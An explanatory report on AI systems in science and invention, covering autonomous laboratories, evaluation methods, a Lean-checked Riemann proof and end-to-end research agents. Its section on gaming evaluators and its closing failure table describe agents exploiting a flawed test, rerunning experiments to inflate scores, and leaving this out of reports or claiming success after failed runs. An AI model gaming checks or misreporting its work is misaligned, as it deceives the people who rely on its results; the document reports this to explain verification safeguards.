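2. Software turns the proposal into instructions for each machine, such as how much of each ingredient to dispense, and checks that the machines can follow them.
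3. Robots mix the ingredients, fill a mould and heat it.
4. An instrument measures the grip of the finished sample.
5. The result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next sample.

Mistakes in the second step are more serious than they would be in a purely digital task. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 review, notes that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

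Many laboratories choose the next experiment with a method called Bayesian optimization. A statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment, along with how far off the prediction might be. A second formula then weighs the likely gain against the uncertainty. A common choice is expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(f(x) - f_{\text{best}},\, 0\right)\right],$$

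where $f(x)$ is the unknown result of experiment $x$ and $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best result so far. A worse result counts as zero rather than as a loss, because the laboratory still has its earlier best. Here is an invented example in which the best rubber so far has a grip of 50:

| Curing temperature | Predicted grip | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
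| 155 °C, close to the best sample | 51 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 185 °C, far from any sample | 47 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 120 °C, close to a poor sample | 40 | 2 | 0.0 |

The laboratory would try 185 °C next, although the model predicts a worse rubber there. The chance of beating 50 is about 35%, but the improvement could be large. If the sample scores 44, the model assigns a higher probability to poor results near 185 °C, and 155 °C becomes the better choice.

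A language model can also choose experiments to test an explanation. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, trying conditions they expected to fail as well as ones they expected to work. The agents found that the film starts to crystallize abruptly above a certain temperature and grows best between 650 and 690 °C. An ordinary optimizer might also have found a good temperature, but would not have explained why the others were worse.

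### A-Lab and the 41 materials

A-Lab, which the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder runs at Berkeley, became the best-known self-driving laboratory in November 2023, when his team reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The team had given the lab 58 targets that should be stable according to computer calculations.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory that uses software and robots to make inorganic materials. One model, trained on published recipes, proposed up to five sets of starting powders for each target material, and another proposed a heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software used the pattern to estimate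 how much of the target material the sample contained. If the amount was too low, an algorithm chose new powders to avoid the reactions that had gone wrong.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined A-Lab's claimed successes and concluded that none of the materials was new. The calculations had given each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed materials were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have X-ray patterns that are very hard to tell apart. A chemist claiming a new material has to rule out known materials that would explain the same pattern, and A-Lab's automated analysis could not do that reliably.

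Ceder replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly analyze the samples better, but that his team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, as Chemistry World reported. In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues, in an *Author Correction*, explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After checking the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of what were now 57 targets and classed four as inconclusive. (A February 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still gives the figure of 41 new compounds.)

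The corrected results are evidence that A-Lab can make a requested material, often with impurities, but not that it can discover a new one. Only 30% of its 353 recipes worked, so its success came largely from making many attempts. Most of the successes did not depend on the feedback loop, since 30 of the 36 materials came from the initial recipes based on the literature. People later made two more of the targets by regrinding failed samples and heating them to higher temperatures, which A-Lab's algorithm could not do.

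People also keep the laboratory running. If a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out at night, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. Researchers set the direction of the work and improve the machines. They once had to attach a fake finger to a device so the robots could switch it on.

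### Cheaper protein from 36,000 mixtures

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had lowered the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture needs this extract (called lysate), DNA that encodes the protein, and many cheaper ingredients. The goal was to make a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

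Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how GPT-5 and laboratory robots searched for cheaper mixtures for making protein. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times alongside controls. A program rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory then filled and incubated the plates, and an instrument measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 analyzed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. In six months the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated from the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

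Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols, prepared the lysate, and loaded and unloaded the supplies. When GPT-5's notes showed that identical mixtures were giving very different results, staff reformulated several ingredients and tested them by hand. Partway through, they improved the lysate and changed the DNA. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper containing the best published recipe. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

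The costs also suggest that GPT-5 deserves only part of the credit. Lysate and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe. Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both, with 25% lysate instead of 30% and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. All the best mixtures used Ginkgo's amounts. A litre of the cheapest mixture cost about $1,283, compared with $1,676 for the published one, and roughly five-sixths of that saving came from lysate and DNA. GPT-5's contribution is clearer in the other ingredients, which it chose. Their cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein.

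Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed in the main search had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left each well with only glucose and ribose from GPT-5's ingredient list. The results were less robust for other proteins. One of the best mixtures made detectable amounts of nine of the twelve tested, so a new protein may need its own search.

### From a design to a working object

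Designing an object involves more choices than adjusting a mixture. At Duke University, a group of AI agents designs metamaterials, whose unusual properties come from the shapes of many small features rather than from their chemistry. A user specifies how the material should respond to electromagnetic waves, and many different shapes might produce that response. One agent organizes simulated examples, another writes a neural network that predicts the response from the shape, and a third checks the work. A fourth starts with random shapes and uses the network to adjust them towards the desired response, while a coordinating agent decides whether more data would help.

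Duke University's *"Virtual Scientists" Could Soon Unlock New Frontiers of Research* (2025) reports that, over thousands of trials, the AI agents did worse on average than the laboratory's earlier PhD students, but their best designs came close to the students'. The best result matters more than the average because an engineer needs only one good design. The researchers chose problems they had already solved and programmed the agents to follow the researchers' own method. The process ended with a design on a computer, so no one had to stock or repair laboratory equipment.

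JARVIS, the agent at the University of Georgia, builds what it designs. In *JARVIS*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked it for a notch filter, a circuit that removes one frequency from a signal, in this case the 60 Hz of the American power grid. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, turned the request into four numerical checks, chose a circuit and drew the board. It then rehearsed all 42 steps in a digital twin, a simulation of the equipment that it had built from 3D scans. The rehearsal exposed five mistakes, including one in the test plan, which skipped the frequencies closest to 60 Hz and would have rejected a working board.

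After a person approved the plan, a robot arm carried the board between a printer that draws circuits in silver ink, a machine that places components and a test station. When the printer failed to recognize a tool, the agent had the arm remove and refit it. The run took 2 hours and 39 minutes. The finished board reduced the 60 Hz signal to about 1/340 of its strength, better than the 1/100 the agent had required. But it weakened very low frequencies too much, so it failed one of the four checks. The agent traced the fault to the electrical load on the circuit's output and designed a replacement, which it had rehearsed but not yet built.

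No one intervened during the run, but people had provided the equipment and stated what they needed, and one of them stood by the emergency stop throughout. The circuit was a classic design, so JARVIS built a known kind of device to order and did not invent a new one. A single run can't show how reliable JARVIS is. Zhou and colleagues compare the board to the work of a capable newcomer, with some long connections that an experienced designer would have avoided.

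### Agents that extend the laboratory

A conventional self-driving laboratory can run only the procedures that engineers prepared it for. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, used GPT-6 Astra to add new ones. From photographs, equipment documents and camera measurements, the agent built a digital twin and worked out how a robot arm should move samples between instruments. It then prepared 96 wells of ingredients for quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, and had the arm seal the plate and load it into an instrument that monitored it for eight hours. In another test, the agent designed a holder to keep vials in place in a device, 3D-printed it, and used a robot arm to press it into position.

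People prepared the chemical solutions, filled the first plate by hand and approved the plan. During development, they also had to step in when agents kept exchanging messages without resolving a disagreement. On another system, an operator helped work out how far to lower a needle, because the cameras couldn't show it. The most ambitious demonstrations, including a robot that carries samples between floors, ran only in simulation.

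Google's VERID, a similar system for biology, tracks the robot, liquids and supplies before it sends any commands. 科学网's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026) reports that in one experiment the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but a control test showed that the molecule didn't recognize its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls VERID a research prototype, and its staff still review the molecules and plans and supervise the robot.

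At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an updated robot scientist called Eve identifies its own questions about baker's yeast and proposes experiments to answer them, according to the university's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026). This automates part of choosing what to study, although people had already chosen the organism.

### Robots in manufacture

To put a physical invention to use, someone has to make it in quantity. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and people had designed both the parts and the production lines. If the rate applies to each part, a person or another machine would have to deal with 40 failures in every thousand parts.

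General-purpose language models are less dependable at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. This result is not directly comparable with the Mercedes-Benz robot's, because that robot repeated one kind of job in a real factory, while the language models attempted varied tasks in a simulator.

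A new product may need movements that a robot has never practised, and success can vary greatly between similar movements. Gemini Robotics 2, the July 2026 predecessor of Google's latest model, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Installing a bulb requires lining up the thread first. A factory can avoid some of these difficulties with a fixture or a specialized machine, but somebody has to design and install it for each product.

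### Why physical work is slower

A faster AI model would have saved little time on the circuit board. Heating and cooling took 93 of the 159 minutes, and the robot arm's work took another 33. Running many experiments side by side, as Ginkgo did, doesn't shorten the wait for each round of results. Ginkgo's reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, and the main search had only six rounds.

Researchers disagree about how much this delay matters. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the number of experimental rounds is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-worthy discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than by the number of experiments. Both may be right about different work, since more rounds would help someone improve a protein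 mixture but may not help someone studying the wrong mechanism.

Materials add to the cost of every attempt. Smith and colleagues found that reagents and disposable supplies cost more than staff in an autonomous laboratory. Some ideas also went untested because nobody sold the ingredients, including most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested. Unlike a coding agent, which can write a missing component itself, a laboratory agent usually has to wait for a delivery.

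Equipment can also fail without producing an error message, as Bai and colleagues found with some devices, which left the agent unable to tell success from failure. Better sensors can help. Their robot needed force sensors to insert samples into tight spaces because the cameras and the digital twin were not precise enough.

Safety checks slow the work further, especially when the task is new. At the University of Georgia, every new robot movement runs slowly at first, with a person at the emergency stop. Experience may justify relaxing these rules for familiar tasks, but an inventing machine will keep attempting new ones. Developers also can't rely on the language model to refuse dangerous commands. Bai and colleagues enforce speed limits and emergency stops outside the model, citing tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions.

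Good simulators would avoid many of these delays, but they leave out things that matter. Errors in the stability calculations probably explain three of A-Lab's 17 failures, and more robotic work would not have fixed them. JARVIS's digital twin wrongly predicted that the filter would pass its low-frequency check because it assumed too light an electrical load. The agent needed a real board to find the error, and its corrected simulation then closely matched the measurements.

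## Telling whether an invention works

JARVIS found the fault in its circuit board because a test station measured the board against requirements set in advance. Evaluation methods differ greatly in how much a passing result proves. In November 2026, computers confirmed every step of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but few inventions can be checked so completely. Many AI research systems rely on a language model to judge their work, and some agents have raised their scores without improving anything.

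### What a passing result settles

This table starts with the evaluators that settle their question most firmly:

| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A precisely stated claim follows from accepted axioms | The claim may not be the one people had in mind |
| Exact test | A program gives the right output for the inputs tried | Inputs that nobody tried |
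| Physical experiment | This object had the measured effect under these conditions | Other conditions, slow wear, or a wrong reading of the measurement |
| Trial with users | The invention helped these people | Rare harms and people unlike the volunteers |
| Simulator | The design works if the simulator's assumptions are true | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Model judge | A trained model rates the design highly | Mistakes the model shares, and its own preferences |

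The evaluators in the table test different things, so none replaces the others. For the jar opener, a proof could establish that a cone of a certain angle never slips, given a formula for friction. The inventor would need a force gauge to check whether the formula holds for wet rubber, and volunteers to check whether people with arthritis can hold the handle.

Experiments are stronger evidence than simulations because a real object is subject to effects that the designer forgot. Somebody still has to interpret the measurements, and A-Lab's software could not do this reliably.

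AI models can be unreliable judges, though their speed makes them attractive where no better test exists. In tests of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and were sometimes more biased.

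### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This would limit how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper.

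Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. A program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check of this kind, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

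The kernel can't tell whether the statement is the one that mathematicians care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. The post lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for Alpöge's within about a day:

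1. **Is the statement right?** The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
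4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) concludes that both the statement and the proof are correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a further check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also confirmed a much shorter version, of 76,000 lines, that appeared five days after the first.

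Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach over months of repeated work with Claude, so the proof is not an example of AI working alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between this proof and the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So a person's guidance is not always necessary in mathematics.

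The checks don't explain the proof either. According to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument, but it still relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. An engineer with an invention that had been checked but not explained could use it safely for its verified purpose, but would struggle to adapt it to another.

### Why inventions rarely get such a check

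An inventor usually starts without a complete statement of the goal, whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even though no one has proved it. For example, the goal of making a jar opener that helps people with weak hands leaves open how weak the hands are, which lids count and how much effort is acceptable. Even if the inventor specifies all of these, the opener might meet every requirement and still pinch people's fingers.

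Stating the goal can be hard even in mathematics. In 2026, the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an enormous class of mathematical symmetries. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the "sporadic" groups. He considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

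People can also mistake a proof of one claim for a proof of another. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its October results, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume that a machine had checked the whole paper.

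An invention's success also depends on things that a proof can't cover. Engineers can prove that a processor's logic follows its specification, but the proof doesn't rule out a chip ruined by dust in the factory or a specification that meets nobody's needs. An invention that passes its tests can also fail later as materials such as rubber age, while a mathematical proof remains valid.

### How agents game an evaluator

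In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia's chips. The test scored each new program on its speed and required it to give the same output as the original. Sakana reported large speedups. After outside programmers tried the code, the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, which in some cases let programs avoid the check for correct answers.

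A flaw in how a test handles memory can reward a useless program. The test runs the original program first, and the correct answer stays in the chip's memory. The new program then requests memory for its output, receives the same block and returns it without calculating anything. The test records a correct answer and a very short running time. A language model doesn't have to plan this, because if one variant in thousands does it by accident, the search will keep that variant for its top score.

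An agent can also inflate its score without any bug. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. When the agents struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. By luck alone, the best of ten identical runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Both agents had recognized in their working notes that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

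Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. After discounting the reruns and a loss of training speed, they found that Sol had achieved 15% of the improvement from a technique published by human researchers, and Fable 5 none. A user who read only the agents' reports would have thought that both had succeeded.

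### Repairing the test

The general fix for a flaw like Sakana's is to keep the candidate program away from anything that reveals or changes its grade. The evaluator can run each program separately with cleared memory, give it new random inputs, and calculate the right answers only after the program has finished. It can also reject impossible results, such as a program that appears to run faster than the chip can calculate. Sakana made its test more robust after the error was discovered.

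The people who checked the Riemann proof took similar precautions. They exported the proof as inert data so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checkers. They also used several checkers written in different programming languages. Lean's developers had recently had to deal with a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through, so this was a sensible response.

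A researcher can guard against lucky runs by fixing the number of attempts in advance, then retesting the winner with different random numbers, a test that a genuine improvement should pass and a lucky result usually won't. The final test can also differ from the one used in the search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents use public benchmarks to develop training methods that would reduce faults such as deception in language models. The team then tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over, so the agents had not merely learned to exploit the original benchmarks.

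A final test loses its value if its results go back into the search, because the agent can then optimize for that test too. Developers who keep running an inventing system therefore need someone to continue writing new tests.

### The verification gap

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research and examines what their developers publish for others to check. It is based on a search for work up to June 2026 and a detailed study of 24 systems, most of which do AI research on computers. It calls the difference between completing a research task and giving others a way to verify the result the "verification gap".

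Of the 24 systems, 20 came with their code. Only 9 came with execution records or "seeds" (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), which a reviewer needs to reproduce a particular run. Developers explained how they had selected the results they showed for 16 systems, but they reported a method for checking that the ideas were new for only 9. People still took part in at least one step of 21 systems, often by supplying the topic.

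Ding and colleagues list ten representative systems. Language models judged the output of five, alone or alongside people, including both versions of The AI Scientist. For another of the five, Jr. AI Scientist, the developers also assessed the output. Three other systems had only benchmark scores. Ding and colleagues give no overall rate for judging by models.

Nine of the 24 surveyed systems used each result to decide what to do next. Seven of these relied on an internal score or something similar, and the developers of another had published no evidence that its feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that didn't use a language model, made choices that depended on an outside check. But the survey includes few laboratories. GPT-5's search for cheaper protein mixtures would probably qualify too, since measurements from each round shaped the next.

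The percentages are rough. A second reader who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the original labels only 50% of the time on autonomy and 60% of the time on novelty checks. The labels matched 90% of the time on which materials the developers had released, so the figures for code and execution records are more reliable.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI graded models as it would grade its employees, without automatic scores or model judges. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six recent models met Epoch's standard on any task drawn from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but people grading by hand found a large difference in the quality of their work, with Astra averaging 65% and Fable 17 points more.

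On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This bias is a serious fault in an autonomous invention system, which has to choose what to keep without human help. Such a system could make a good design, replace it with a worse one and score the change as an improvement.

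In an earlier round of the test, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that a better score might not have exposed. While running a pilot study of other AI models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its data were accurate, but it had misunderstood what caused the failures.

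A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the requirements, but Hong and colleagues would still have rejected or sent back every report and design if an employee had submitted it. However, no model passed any task partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data center, so a paying customer would accept some work that falls below the employee standard.

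### Is checking easier than inventing?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Alpöge and Claude worked for months on the Riemann hypothesis, while the main checks took about a day. If this holds for inventions, machines could do the difficult searching, and people or other machines could confirm the results in much less time.

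AI is also making some kinds of checking much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model verify their own papers in Lean. In September 2026, an Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last of 100 theorems on a well-known 20-year-old list of challenges, according to *FLT* (Xena, 2026). Formal checking also finds human errors. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and proved the result by another route (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). When a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

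These examples support automated checking in fields where people can say exactly what a correct answer is. Even there, the Riemann checks took a single day but depended on years of work on Lean and Mathlib. In other fields, people can still have to do much of the checking. Epoch needed people to grade its tasks by hand, and Owen and Bye had to review everything the agents reported. The study of 20 models also gives reason not to expect model judges to become impartial simply by becoming more capable.

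Testing may be the slowest part of inventing a physical product. The inventor could print a new cone in an afternoon, but if the rubber loses its grip after two years, she would have to wait two years to see it happen under normal conditions. She could speed up the ageing by keeping samples in a hot oven, as manufacturers do, but she would need evidence that a month in the oven does the same damage as two years in a kitchen drawer. The most direct way to get that evidence is to leave some cones in a drawer for two years and compare them with the heated samples.

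## Running a whole research project unattended

An agent that runs a whole project builds each stage on its own earlier work, with nobody to catch a bad idea or a wrong measurement. Several systems went from an idea to a finished report in 2025 and 2026, though people often stepped in. The systems that worked without human involvement have not yet produced a result that advanced their field. The most useful results came from agents when people chose the problems and wrote the tests.

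### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist writes complete papers about machine learning. Sakana AI and its university partners worked on it for a year and a half, and its first version needed a working program to start from. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe a later version that starts from a research theme, which the user names. It has four phases:

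1. A language model proposes ideas, each with a problem, a method and an expected result. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. The system writes code for an experiment, runs it and explores variations in a tree search.
3. It writes a paper from its notes and graphs, adds citations, and uses a model that can read images to check that each figure matches its caption.
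4. An automated reviewer scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

Each node in the search tree is one version of the experiment, with its plan, code and results. If the code crashes, or the image-reading model finds a fault in the graphs, the system marks the node as faulty. It then extends several nodes at once, repairing faulty ones or refining the most promising of those that worked. In four stages, the system gets a prototype to run, tunes its settings, carries out the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from it.

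In one run, the first node trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the answer. The aim was to make the network rely less on colour by slowing down part of the learning. Later nodes fixed a crash, rebalanced the data to include every combination of colour and digit, and repeated the test on pictures of birds. Producing a complete paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

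### Three papers at a workshop

The team tested The AI Scientist by submitting three of its papers, with the organizers' consent, to a workshop on disappointing results in deep learning at the 2025 ICLR conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach it. The organizers would probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any AI-written paper.

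The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team itself judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

People also chose which papers to submit. According to the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a freely posted version of the same work, the system generated 161 ideas, and people kept three. Those three led to 30 experiment attempts and 37 drafts, from which people kept one attempt and one draft for each idea. They did not edit the papers. The team argues that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with many others. But someone would still have had to pick out those three, and that choice is part of inventing.

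The automated reviewer might eventually do this job. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human reviewers at ICLR. For a human benchmark, they used an experiment in which another conference, NeurIPS, sent the same papers to two committees. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates of agreement with the human decision, one for papers that humans accepted and one for papers they rejected.

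| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test because the model can't have seen those decisions in training. The automated reviewer matches the humans on average, but it accepts about half of the bad papers, whereas human committees reject many good ones. If a system wrote 100 papers and 10 deserved acceptance, the reviewer would accept about 8 of those 10 and about 47 of the other 90 at the 2025 rates, so a person would still have to sort through the accepted papers.

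Newer language models tended to earn The AI Scientist higher scores, but this same reviewer gave the scores.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to using peer review as the test at all. In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Developers can also generate papers cheaply, submit many and mention only the acceptances. The second criticism applies less to The AI Scientist, because its team disclosed all three submissions and sent them nowhere else.

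A paper from another system, Zochi, got into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference. People prepared the manuscript and helped answer the reviewers. The AI Scientist's developers say that people also steered Zochi's experiments, so the paper's acceptance is weaker evidence of what a system can do alone.

### Open questions and expert graders

Kirgis and colleagues published a stricter test in August 2026. They gave an agent the central question from each of two research papers that were not yet public. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a top conference. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

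One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a type of model that works with tables have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web.

The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering, repairing rented GPUs that kept crashing, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished papers. The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

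The agents responded badly when those ideas ran into problems. They tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no approach of this kind could work. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

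Both agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to redesign their experiments, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also forgot instructions as the days went by, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

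The runs were not fully unattended. People fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software, to check whether their setup had caused the faults. Most of the same faults recurred, although this agent found a more realistic dataset. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

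The study's sample of two questions is small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the unused budgets and abandoned plans appear in the agents' logs, so the diagnosis doesn't depend only on the graders' judgment. It may not apply to the stronger models that have appeared since.

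### Six ways to fail

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had found some of the same problems with older models. They built a chain of six agents, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude writing the code and the paper. Of four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper, three failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth led to a paper that Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted along with 47 others from 254 submissions. Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failures:

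| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | The coding agent kept using outdated commands, although it had the current documentation |
| Drifting from the plan | When training hit a time limit, the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, familiar one |
| Losing track of earlier work | It made up new settings instead of using the agreed ones, and called its own functions incorrectly |
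| Overexcitement | It reported success after experiments that had clearly failed |
| Too little knowledge of the field | It went on testing an idea when the standard method, run for comparison, scored 95% below its published level |
| Poor scientific taste | It ran an experiment only once, so luck could explain the result, and approved a plan too large for its computer |

These failures make each other worse. If an agent simplifies a method but reports success, the next agent in the chain reads that report and can easily miss the simplification. Trehan and Chopra found that their evaluating agent often relied on such summaries instead of the raw results. They recommend checking the raw data at every stage.

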